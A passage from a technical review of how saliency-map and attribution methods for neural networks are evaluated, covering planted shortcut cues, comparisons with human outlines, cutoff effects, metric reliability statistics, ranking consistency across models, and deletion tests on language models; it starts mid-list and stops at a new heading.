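1. Take photographs of two bird species, keep each label with probability r and swap it otherwise. At r = ½, nothing in the photographs predicts the new labels.
2. Alter every image that now has the positive label, for example by adding a watermark, blurring the periphery or darkening the centre.
3. Train a network, and use it only if it is accurate on new images.

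A network that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. With r = ½, a network that is 95% accurate must be using the altered region. The score for a map is

share in region = Σ |scoreᵢ| over the region / Σ |scoreᵢ| over the whole image

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks this way and used the 70 that exceeded 95% accuracy to test the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP. They expected shares near 100%, but no method achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average share of 69% for regions covering 40% of the image. A random map would score 40%, so SHAP was about halfway between random and perfect.

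The gradient and Grad-CAM pass the randomization test, but they did not reliably highlight the only useful cue in the image. Finding such shortcuts is perhaps the most common use of saliency maps.

An expected share of nearly 100% is too strict, however. The rest of the image may move the class score a little, even if high accuracy shows that it rarely changes the predicted class. Suppose a watermark contributes 10 to the score, and each of 10,000 other pixels contributes 0.001 or −0.001 at random. The other pixels typically shift the total by only about 0.1, so the network is almost always right. But the absolute values of their contributions add up to 10, so a perfectly accurate map gives the watermark a share of only 50%.

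### Shortcuts that the developer does not know about

A developer who suspects that a network relies on a watermark can test this by adding and removing the watermark. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, therefore asked whether saliency maps reveal a shortcut to someone who isn't looking for it. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and gave the images of one class a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if adding it to other images changed the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

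The table shows SSIM values for the hospital tag in hand X-rays, where the task was to estimate bone age.

| Method | Map and tag, network relies on tag | Map and tag, normal network | Maps of the two networks, tag present | Maps of the two networks, no tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
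| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

Guided Backpropagation was the best method for finding the tag when the network relied on it. But it also marked the tag more strongly than any other method did when the network ignored the tag, so Adebayo and colleagues consider it the most prone to false alarms. Its maps for the two networks were the most alike, which fits its failure in the randomization test.

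But subtracting the second column from the first gives a less damning result. The similarity of Guided Backpropagation's maps to the tag rose by 0.20 when the network relied on the tag, compared with 0.09 for the gradient and 0.21 for Integrated Gradients. The rise was 0.13 on knee X-rays and 0.07 on dogs, larger than for any other method. The maps therefore responded to what the network had learned about the tag, perhaps because a few sharp letters are the kind of local detail that early layers detect.

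The last column represents a developer who has no tagged images to look at. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reliably reveal an unknown tag. This conclusion is hard to check for the noisier methods, because a similarity of 0.37 might reflect the shortcut or might be normal for any two networks trained from different random seeds. Every method had difficulty with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

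Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, show how misleading these similarity scores can be. In a toy task where a stripe indicated the class, an ideal map scored 1.000 for similarity to the correct answer, and a map of pure noise scored 0.965. The constants in the SSIM formula could explain this. If the variances of two unrelated patches add up to only 0.0003 and C₂ is 0.01, the second factor in the formula is 0.01 / 0.0103, or 0.97. Adebayo and colleagues found a similarity below 0.001 between their noise images, so the problem depends on the scale of the maps.

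Cardozo and colleagues propose a different measure. They trained 100 networks with a shortcut and 100 without it. They then used the maps from 70 networks in each group to train a classifier to tell the groups apart, and tested it on maps from the remaining 60. An accuracy of 50% would mean that the classifier detected no information about the shortcut in the maps. When the shortcut was a stripe, the classifier was right for 83% of maps overall, and for 90% even when the image belonged to the affected class but had no stripe. The maps evidently contain traces of the shortcut that people often can't see. But the classifier learned from labelled examples of this shortcut, and a developer looking for an unknown shortcut doesn't have such examples.

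People did poorly when they used the maps to judge networks. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a network. With SmoothGrad maps, the median rating for a network that relied on a shortcut was 3, whether or not the researchers had warned the participants about possible shortcuts. Without any explanation, the median was 4. Only participants who had been warned and who used TCAV, a method that measures a network's reliance on a concept chosen by the user, rejected the network, with a median of 2. In the earlier study with 54 participants, the median rating for a network that relied on backgrounds was 2 with gradient or SmoothGrad maps, compared with 4 for a normal network. With Integrated Gradients, both networks had a median of 3.

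### Questions about computer-generated scenes

In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) built a test that doesn't require altering the images or the network. It uses CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated pictures of simple solid shapes with questions about them, such as what colour the small metal sphere is. The 10,000 test pictures each contain three to ten objects on a plain grey surface that gives no clue to the answer. The program that writes each question also records which objects the question concerns, and the mask is made from that record. The test has 39,761 simple questions about a single object and 100,000 complex ones that may involve counting or comparing several.

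They trained a network to answer the questions and evaluated ten saliency methods with two measures. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total score that falls inside the mask. Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the K highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the mask, where K is the number of pixels in the mask.

Some backpropagation methods did better on this test than on the randomization test, and Arras and colleagues note that some of their findings contradict earlier comparisons. They argue that the earlier tests were unfair because changing the model or the images meant the tests no longer evaluated the explanation of the actual prediction.

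Another, more specific explanation is that the test checks whether a map finds the right object, not whether it explains the answer. The relevant object is the same sphere whether the network answers "red" or "blue". Sixt and colleagues proved that positive-only LRP rules lose information about which output they explain, but that loss does not lower their scores on this test. The question can still affect the map, because it changes the activations inside the network, and LRP multiplies weights by activations. A map can therefore pick out the right sphere for every question without showing why the network answered red instead of blue.

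Noise, which helps a method in the randomization test, hurts it in CLEVR-XAI, because specks scattered outside the object lower both scores.

Arras and colleagues argue that critics shouldn't expect saliency maps for ordinary classifiers to differ for every class. A network trained on ImageNet detects all the important features in a picture and combines them into class scores only in its last layer, so similar maps for different classes are unsurprising. This is a reasonable point about maps that show which parts of a picture the network uses, but it doesn't help a user who wants to know which features counted for one class and against another.

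### How fair are planted features?

Planting a cue controls what information is available, but the network may use it in a way the researchers did not intend. In the watermark experiment, only positive images are marked. The network may classify an image as negative because the corner where the watermark would be is empty, and a faithful map should then highlight that corner. If one class has a watermark at the top and the other at the bottom, the network could classify images using the top edge alone. Zhou and colleagues therefore count every region that any alteration could have affected, and criticize earlier tests for counting only the cue present in each image. They found that maps often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. For example, Integrated Gradients with a black reference can never highlight an empty corner that is black.

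Rao and colleagues removed this ambiguity by using networks in which some regions of the image cannot affect a given output. Suppose the left half of an image feeds only output A and the right half only output B. The right half should then score zero in any map for A. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and occlusion all pass this test automatically. Grad-CAM can fail it, because it averages each filter's derivative over all positions. A filter that supports A on the left gets a positive weight, and the map then highlights the right half wherever the same filter is active. Guided Backpropagation passes because no signal can travel back to the disconnected half. The test therefore cannot detect the fault that the randomization test revealed in that method.

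Artificial cues may also be unlike natural ones. *AttributionLab* (2023), which uses fully synthetic settings, concedes that these may seem primitive next to real data, but defends them as a controlled way to check methods before deployment. Yang and Kim similarly argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. This argument gives stronger grounds for rejecting a method that fails than for trusting one that passes, and even a failure may be specific to one kind of task. Guided Backpropagation, for example, passed when tested on tasks that Yona and Greenfeld designed.

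Some planted cues are realistic. The identification codes that document classifiers use as a shortcut are small pieces of text, much like a hospital tag. But a small tag with sharp edges also suits methods that highlight edges, and the results with a blurred background show how much worse these methods do without sharp edges. Many natural shortcuts, such as a scanner's noise or a file's compression, are spread over the whole picture. Masks can't be used to test whether a map reveals these shortcuts, because they aren't in one place.

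Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run", in which developers train a network that must use a known cue and check that their chosen method finds it. This check is more useful than a general ranking of methods, especially if the planted cue resembles the shortcut the developers worry about.

### Comparing maps with human outlines

Most images have no planted cue, so many studies compare maps with outlines drawn by people. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) assembled eight image collections for this purpose in *Saliency-Bench*. They call agreement with the annotations "alignment" and measure faithfulness separately, using the insertion score. In three of the collections, they use the outline of the animal or object in place of a human explanation.

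A map's agreement with a human-drawn outline measures its plausibility. If a second annotator drew a tighter outline, the score would change even though the network and the map stayed the same. Arras and colleagues also cite classifiers that rely on the surroundings, failing to recognize a cow on a beach or seeing sheep in an empty green landscape. A faithful map of the second mistake would highlight parts of the landscape, since the image contains no sheep.

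Cedro and Chlebus faced this ambiguity in May 2026 when they asked whether saliency maps are better for larger networks. They compared 11 networks with between 7 million and 303 million parameters, using five saliency methods and three image collections. In most comparisons, the larger networks' maps did not agree better with the outlines. Pretraining usually improved the predictions but did not consistently improve the agreement. Some networks predicted well even though their maps barely agreed with the outlines. These networks may have relied on a shortcut, or the saliency methods may have been wrong about them, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

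Scores also depend on the size of the outlines, which cover 29.7% of the average pet photograph but only 1.4% of the average X-ray of a collapsed lung. A random map would score roughly those percentages on relevance rank accuracy, so a score of 0.25 would be worse than random for pets but far better than random for lungs. Small outlines are also a problem for coarse maps. In a ResNet, one cell of the usual 7×7 Grad-CAM grid covers 1,024 pixels of a 224×224 image, while the average lung outline covers 709.

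### Cutoffs and the size of the object

Another common score is intersection over union. It turns the map into a region by keeping every pixel above a cutoff, and then compares the region A with the outline G:

overlap = |A ∩ G| / |A ∪ G|

Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, measured how much the cutoff matters, using 500 photographs of skin lesions and a ResNet-18 trained to recognize melanoma. Scores in each map ran from 0 to 1. XRAI adds up Integrated Gradients scores over regions of the image.

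| Method | Cutoff 0.3 | Cutoff 0.5 | Cutoff 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 |

LIME rises from fourth place to first as the cutoff increases. Its own score never changes, evidently because its maps contained only two values, so every cutoff selected the same region. Aksoy writes that the cutoff can alter rankings by more than 200 percentage points, but that figure compares Integrated Gradients' overlap at single cutoffs with its score across all cutoffs. Plain Integrated Gradients ranked last at all three cutoffs.

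To avoid choosing a single cutoff, Aksoy uses the area under the curve of overlap against cutoff, for cutoffs from 0.05 to 0.95. The result still depends on how the scores are spread between 0 and 1. For example, if four pixels score 1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, and the object consists of the first two, the area is 0.61. Taking the square root of every score raises the area to 0.65, even though the order of the pixels stays the same. Relevance rank accuracy avoids this problem because it uses only the order.

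The size of the lesion also changed the ranking. Grad-CAM's area rose from 0.046 on small lesions to 0.171 on large ones, which moved it from sixth of the seven methods to third. A version of Integrated Gradients that uses blurred images scored 0.096 on both small and large lesions and fell from second to sixth. Part of the increase for large lesions is automatic. These lesions cover at least 14% of the image, so a map that highlighted everything would have an overlap of at least 0.14 at every cutoff and an area of about 0.13 or more. Fake-CAM, the useless map that leaves out a single pixel, would therefore beat three of the seven methods on large lesions.

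### Guessing the centre

In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest-scoring pixel lies inside the object. People tend to photograph things in the middle of the frame, so guessing the centre of the image already does well, as Arras and colleagues note. A method that tends to highlight the centre benefits in the same way.

Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, used controls that included a centre guess, random noise and an edge map. They had built a detector for AI-generated photographs in product reviews and wanted maps that could serve as evidence when a platform rejects a photograph. They accepted a map only if deleting its highest-ranked region lowered the detector's score by more than the best control did, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

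On 368 photographs with a local AI edit, the best map located the edit only as well as guessing the centre of the image. In the deletion test, removing what the map highlighted lowered the detector's score significantly more than removing random regions, on both edited and fully generated images. Removing the centre did not beat removing random regions on edited images, and did worse on generated ones. Two maps can therefore match the mask of an edit equally well even though only one of them gives information about the detector.

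Kuturin and colleagues compared 17 maps with random noise. Twelve beat it on edited images and eight on generated ones, but no version of Grad-CAM did. No map beat random noise with an earlier detector, which called 96 of 100 edited photographs real. That detector hardly reacted to the edits, so there was little for a map to explain. The masks also didn't always match the edits. They mark the region that the researchers asked an editing tool to change, but with one of the three tools, about a third of the changed area typically lay outside that region.

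### Warning of a classifier's errors at a new hospital

A map that only measures plausibility could still be useful if implausible maps tended to accompany wrong predictions. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria tested this in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (November 2026). They trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested both on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions, and between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were false.

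They summarized each map by its enrichment:

enrichment = share of saliency on the chest / share of the image that the chest covers

A map spread evenly over the image has an enrichment of 1. The researchers compared enrichment with the network's confidence, measured as the distance between its output and the threshold for reporting a finding. For each signal, they calculated the probability that a correct report scores higher than a false one, so 0.5 means the signal is useless. The last column shows the result of adding enrichment to an error detector that they had fitted at the NIH from the network's confidence and the consistency of its output on slightly altered copies of the image.

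| DenseNet-121 with Grad-CAM | Confidence | Enrichment | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |

For both networks at every site, the confidence intervals rule out an improvement of more than 0.011. In Hanoi, adding enrichment made the DenseNet's error detector worse because the relationship between concentration and error had reversed. At the NIH, more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong after adjustment for the other signals, so the detector treated concentration as a sign of error, but in Hanoi concentrated maps were more often right. LIME and SHAP maps of the DenseNet showed a similar shift between the NIH and Hanoi, so the shift was not unique to Grad-CAM.

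The saliency maps passed the randomization test, which checks whether maps depend on the model's weights. After Chapagai and colleagues re-initialized the last layer, the rank correlation between the new maps and the originals was close to zero. But the original maps matched radiologists' outlines much less well than radiologists matched each other's. On 520 findings at Stanford, the DenseNet's highest-scoring point lay inside the reference outline 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for the points that radiologists chose.

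Chapagai and colleagues also point out that for networks like the DenseNet, a Grad-CAM map is not separate evidence about the prediction. The last layer averages each feature map Aₖ over all positions and adds up the averages with weights wₖ, so

class score = bias + average over positions of Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ(i, j)

Apart from a constant factor, the sum on the right is the map that Grad-CAM computes before setting negative values to zero. The map therefore shows where the class score came from, but not whether the score is right.

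The maps may have been faithful despite the poor results. A network can rely on the lungs and still give a false report, and a faithful map would then highlight the lungs. The DenseNet's maps concentrated on the chest for correct and false reports alike, with median enrichments between 1.55 and 1.67. Enrichment is also a coarse summary, and a radiologist looking at the whole map might notice something it misses. As an automatic filter, however, enrichment was clearly worse than confidence. Keeping the half of the DenseNet's reports with the highest confidence lowered the share of false ones in Hanoi from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it only to 50.3%. At the NIH, filtering by enrichment raised the share from 63.6% to 64.8%.

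## Whether rankings hold across images, metrics and kinds of model

In the chest X-ray study, a relationship between saliency maps and errors that held in the NIH data reversed in the data from Hanoi. Rankings of saliency methods may also fail to hold for other networks or images, since most are based on average scores for one network and one set of images. Like any measuring instrument, a metric should at least give consistent readings.

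### Reliability statistics from psychological testing

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, checked this with statistics that psychologists use to evaluate their tests. Psychologists distinguish validity, whether a test measures what it should, from reliability, whether it gives consistent results. Nobody has the correct saliency maps needed to check a metric's validity, but its reliability can be checked without them, and an unreliable metric can't be valid. They treated the network as the person taking the tests, the saliency methods as the tests, each image as an examiner who gives all of them, and the metric's scores as the marks.

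They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 to 86% accuracy and made maps of all 10,000 test images. The methods were the gradient, gradient times input, Deep Taylor Decomposition and DeepSHAP, a fast version of SHAP, with a Sobel edge filter as a control. They scored the maps by pixel flipping in both directions, altering up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels. For a third metric, which they call faithfulness, they altered one pixel at a time and correlated each pixel's saliency with the drop in output. They ran every metric with two replacement values, the mean colour and random colours.

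To find out whether different images give the same ranking of methods, they calculated Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings, and Dₑ is the disagreement that chance alone would produce. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as a sign of unreliability. These are the values without the edge filter:

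| Metric | Mean colour | Random colours |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping, most important first, 100 pixels | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Pixel flipping, least important first, 100 pixels | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Faithfulness | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Including the edge filter raised the highest value to 0.48, because images agreed more about the filter than about the real methods.

An average ranking can be reliable even when alpha is low. Suppose method A beats method B on 60% of images. Two images then give different orders 2 · 0.6 · 0.4 = 48% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so alpha is 1 − 0.48/0.50 = 0.04. But with 10,000 images, the margin of error on the 60% is only about one percentage point, so repeating the test would almost certainly put A first again. For alpha to reach 0.65, A would have to win on about 90% of images. The low values therefore matter most to someone deciding which map of a particular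 scan to trust. They may also reflect real differences between images, since a method can be more faithful on some than on others.

### Agreement between metrics

Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether the metrics agree with each other. For each method, they calculated the rank correlation between two metrics' scores over all the images.

| Metrics | Gradient | Gradient times input | DeepSHAP | Deep Taylor | Edge filter |
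|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness and most important first | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Faithfulness and least important first | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| Most and least important first | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Most important first, random and mean colour | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

They conclude that the metrics do not generally measure the same thing. When the least important pixels are changed first, a good map produces a small drop in output, so the negative values in the second row indicate weak agreement. For the same reason, the 0.77 for DeepSHAP in the third row means that images that scored well in one direction tended to score badly in the other. This could happen even if the maps are not at fault, because some predictions collapse easily whichever pixels change, and both drops are large for those images.

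The average ranking of the methods is a more direct comparison, and it reversed with the order in which pixels were replaced. When the most important pixels were replaced first, gradient times input did best with the mean colour and DeepSHAP with random colours. When the least important were replaced first, gradient times input came last. Deep Taylor Decomposition and the edge filter did best, so a control that does not use the network beat most of the real methods.

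Tomsett and colleagues give two reasons. First, edge-like maps rank large areas of plain colour lowest, and replacing those areas with the mean colour removes little information. Second, some methods give negative scores to pixels that count as evidence against the class. The network was more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so removing this evidence could hardly raise the output, but altering the pixels could still lower it. On the 1,600 images with a confidence of 80% or less, the methods that give negative scores did better than random.

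Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Tomsett and colleagues as showing that the best method by one metric is often the worst by another. Tomsett and colleagues report only a few rankings on one small network, and present them as an illustration that metrics can be unreliable, not as a general result.

*DocXEval* (2026) compares explanation methods for models that process documents, and correlates the rankings that different faithfulness metrics produce across several datasets and models. One metric, sensitivity-n, measures how well the summed scores of a set of features correlate with the change in output when those features are removed together. The sensitivity-n rankings changed little when the share of altered input rose from 20% to 60%, and they correlated moderately, at about 0.5 to 0.65, with those of some other metrics. The rankings from two metrics, infidelity and monotonicity, showed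 no correlation with the rest.

### Choosing between metrics that disagree

In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) give an example in which a network classifies digits pasted onto photographs, and the gradient ranks first or last of three methods depending on the metric. Their framework, MetaQuantus, checks metrics for the same two properties as the reliability scores for the randomization test. A metric's results should stay stable after minor disturbances to the images or weights and change clearly after severe ones. A disturbance counts as minor if it leaves the network's output almost unchanged, which researchers can measure without knowing the correct map. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) applies this kind of check to classifiers of satellite images before ranking any methods. Two faithfulness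 metrics averaged 0.56 and 0.60, and the paper suggests that such metrics have trouble with classes that cover large parts of an image, because the remaining parts contain the same information.

As Hedström and colleagues acknowledge, a reliable metric may still measure the wrong thing. A metric that measured only a map's smoothness could pass both checks, since a little noise in the image might barely affect smoothness while randomizing the model's weights would change it. Requiring stability after minor disturbances can also be too strict, because a model such as max(x1, x2) can switch which feature it uses while its output barely changes, and a good metric should register the switch.

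### Rankings across networks and datasets

In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether a ranking of attribution methods holds for other networks and images. They compared eight gradient-based methods on 13 combinations of six convolutional networks and four image collections (satellite images, food, scenes and ImageNet). For each combination, they removed pixels in two orders, most important first and least important first, which gave 26 rankings. They counted a rank correlation above 0.8 as strong.

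| What changed | Pairs of rankings | Strong correlations |
|---|---|---|
| The network | 18 | 2 |
| The image collection | 18 | 5 |
| The order of removal | 9 | 0 |

Guided Backpropagation did very well on ImageNet with VGG-19 but came third from last on Food-101 with the same architecture. Filling in the removed pixels with ROAD's interpolation didn't make the rankings consistent. No two rankings correlated strongly in the four cases Duan and colleagues tested.

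The limit of 0.8 is demanding for eight methods. If one method drops from first place to fifth and the other seven keep their order, the squared differences in rank add up to 4² + 4 · 1² = 20, and the correlation is 1 − 6 · 20 / 504, or 0.76. Many of the pairs that failed could therefore still have similar rankings.

Measurement noise probably doesn't explain why the rankings change between architectures. When Duan and colleagues saved a ResNet-18 at several stages of its training, the rankings after 100, 150 and 200 passes through the data were nearly identical. But the saved versions share most of their training history, so a stricter check would train the same architecture from several random seeds. If the rankings also agreed across seeds, the differences between architectures would be real, and it would be a mistake to look for one best method.

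Duan and colleagues nevertheless combine the 26 rankings into one leaderboard, called Meta-Rank. It gives each method a score κ, chosen so that for any two methods p and q

κ_p − κ_q ≈ log(P / (1 − P))

where P is the share of cases in which p ranks above q. Gradient times input comes first with 2.32, followed by Integrated Gradients with 2.07 and DeepLIFT with 1.08. DeconvNet is last with −3.97. With natural logarithms, the difference between the top two implies that gradient times input wins about 56% of the time, or in 15 of 26 cases. That is little help to someone with a single network to explain.

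They also hope that a wide range of cases will cancel the bias from removing pixels. Averaging can cancel errors that differ from case to case, but not an advantage the same methods have in every case. The top three methods all measure contributions relative to a reference value, which suits a test that replaces pixels with a fixed value.

### Maps for one class and maps for none

Even on a single network, a comparison can be unfair if the maps measure different things. Grad-CAM explains the score of a chosen class. Attention maps show how much a transformer draws on each patch of the image, whichever class it predicts. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared seven methods of both kinds on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or lesion-free. They removed patches in four ways. Three replaced a patch with a very dark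 value, a very bright value or the scan's minimum. The fourth, attention masking, stopped the transformer from using the patch at all, so it needed no replacement value.

These are deletion scores for some of the class-specific methods, where lower is better:

| Method | Black | Scan's minimum | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
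| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

In Poolpol and colleagues' table, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout are always the top two methods, however patches are removed. They exchange first place, but their confidence intervals overlap every time. This supports a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that the ranking depends strongly on how patches are removed. The methods' distance from random changes much more. With black patches, no method beats random by more than 0.009, while with attention masking, the best two beat it by 0.176. Poolpol and colleagues suggest that fixed replacement values make all methods look like random masking because the altered scans are so unfamiliar. This explanation fits the results for black patches, but filling patches with the scan's minimum value separates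 the best methods from random almost as well as attention masking does.

To compare the two kinds of map fairly, they averaged each class-specific map over the three classes. The scores below are for attention masking.

| Method | Map for one class | Map averaged over classes |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 |
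| Last-layer attention | – | 0.407 |
| Attention Rollout | – | 0.413 |
| Random | 0.512 | 0.512 |

Grad-CAM loses about four-fifths of its lead over random and falls behind both attention methods. The gaps between most of the other methods nearly disappear.

The deletion test follows the output for one class, which explains why information about that class helps a map so much. Suppose one region of a scan adds 3 to the score for "malignant", and another subtracts 4 from that score and adds 4 to the score for "benign". A map for "malignant" ranks the first region higher, and removing that region lowers the score. A map that averages the size of the effects over all three classes gives the regions 1 and 2.7, so the test removes the second region first and the score for "malignant" rises. The averaged map does badly on the test even though it correctly ranks the second region as having the larger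 effect across all the classes.

Besides averaging, Poolpol and colleagues also used absolute gradients for these maps, so part of Grad-CAM's decline could come from losing the gradients' signs. Whether the original comparison was unfair depends on the user's question. A radiologist who asks why the network reported a malignant lesion needs a class-specific map, so it is fair for such a map to have an advantage in the test. But that advantage doesn't show that combining gradients with activations traces what the network uses better than following its attention does.

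Tests designed to compare classes can also favour one kind of map. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) criticizes one such metric because its cutoff works only if many pixels score zero, but maps from transformers often give every pixel some saliency.

### Coarse maps and single pixels

Maps also differ in resolution, and Grad-CAM's grid cells are far larger than single pixels. *NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026) reports that Grad-CAM, two related methods and its own method all scored near zero on a metric that correlates saliency with the effect of altering pixels.

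Coarse saliency maps are almost certain to score low when compared with the effects of single pixels. If a map is constant within each grid cell, its correlation with those effects can be no higher than the square root of the share of their variance that lies between cells. If only 4% of the variance lies between cells, even a perfect coarse map would reach a correlation of only 0.2. Smoothly resizing the grid to fit the image adds differences between neighbouring pixels, but these come from the resizing and not from the network.

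Caicedo and colleagues therefore remove squares instead of pixels. For images at least 224 pixels wide, the squares measure 32×32 pixels, about the size of a Grad-CAM cell. They rank the squares by average saliency, set the highest-ranked ones to zero in ten steps, and average the drop in the class probability. Across 12 combinations of network and dataset, Grad-CAM had the best average at 0.614, followed by Grad-CAM++ at 0.604, their own method at 0.600 and Eigen-CAM at 0.582. Eigen-CAM scored lowest of the four although its maps were the most concentrated, so a sharply focused heatmap doesn't guarantee a good score. The four averages alone can't show whether any of the methods did well, because that requires comparison with a random ranking.

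Removing squares is a poor test of fine maps. Two maps that disagree about every pixel within a square get the same score if their averages match, but people may use a fine map because they need the exact pixels, for example to find a small code on a document. Averaging can also mislead if the scores have no sign. Suppose two pixels in one square contribute 10 and −8 to the output, and two in another contribute 2 each. Removing the first square lowers the output by 2, and removing the second lowers it by 4. The signed averages, 1 and 2, rank the squares correctly, but the averages of absolute values, 9 and 2, reverse the order.

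The share of the image that a region covers matters more than the number of pixels in it. Tomsett and colleagues point out that one pixel covers 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 image, roughly the share that a 9×9 square covers in an ImageNet image. A fair comparison of fine and coarse maps would use several region sizes and report the results for each separately.

### Counting the words that remain

In text, the features are already separate words, but the amount of text left after removal can distort the scores. Decoder-only language models such as Llama write one token at a time and predict each from the text before it. Since deleting words outright produces broken sentences, a common test removes them softly. It keeps the embedding of token i, the list of numbers that represents it, with a probability equal to its saliency sᵢ, and otherwise sets the embedding to zero. Let D be the distance between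 the model's next-token probabilities before and after the change, and D₀ the distance when every embedding is zero. Then

sufficiency = max(0, D₀ − D with salient tokens kept) / D₀

comprehensiveness = (D with salient tokens removed) / D₀

High values are better for both. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, noticed that a method can raise its scores by giving every token more saliency. The expected number of tokens kept is simply the sum of the saliency scores. These are the results for film reviews on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

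| Method | Words kept on average | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores average one half and so keep half of the review, which is why they beat every established method. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention.

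Their correction raises each of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the new scores average to a target π. For example, the scores 0.81, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01 keep 1.1 tokens on average. Their square roots (α = 0.5) are 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, which keep 1.7 tokens on average without changing the order. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the curve. When all methods kept the same share of tokens on average, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both Llama and Mistral, another language model. No method was clearly best at sufficiency, and most beat random scores only when more than half of the text remained.

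Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but the result for Llama depends on one dataset. On the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, the measure goes well above 1, and Grad-ELLM's score of 2.40 there dominates its average. On the other four datasets, Value Zeroing and plain attention each average 0.57, and Grad-ELLM averages 0.55. Huang and Chan also tuned the number of layers Grad-ELLM combines for each dataset and model, using its results on the same two measures. They did not make this adjustment for the other methods.

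### When a method zeroes what the test zeroes

Value Zeroing scores a token by setting its value vector to zero and measuring the effect on the model. The value vector is the information other tokens receive from it through attention. A deletion test that removes tokens and measures the change in probability does almost the same thing, so Huang and Chan expect Value Zeroing to be the upper bound on such a test. This is the same circularity as in image masking.

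Value Zeroing does not give a strict upper bound, because it removes one token at a time. If a review contains both "great" and "superb", and either is enough for a positive verdict, zeroing one changes little. Both words therefore get low scores, even though deleting both would change the verdict.

To reduce the advantage, Huang and Chan counted how often deletion flips the predicted class instead of measuring the change in probability. Value Zeroing still had the best average deletion score on Llama (0.286, against 0.276 for attention), but attention scored higher on Mistral (0.302 against 0.283). When they restored words instead, DeepLIFT did best on Llama and the plain gradient did best on Mistral.

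The handling of attention had a larger effect. After the soft removal of tokens, the model normally recalculates how much attention each token receives. Huang and Chan repeated the test with attention fixed at its original values, which is closer to what Value Zeroing does. On Llama, Value Zeroing rose from eighth of nine methods to first in average comprehensiveness, while Grad-ELLM fell from first to seventh. The test with recalculated attention measures how the model would respond if the words were missing, while the test with fixed attention isolates what the words contributed when the model read the original text. The ranking is meaningful only once a user has decided which of these the map should explain.

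### Saliency without anything to find

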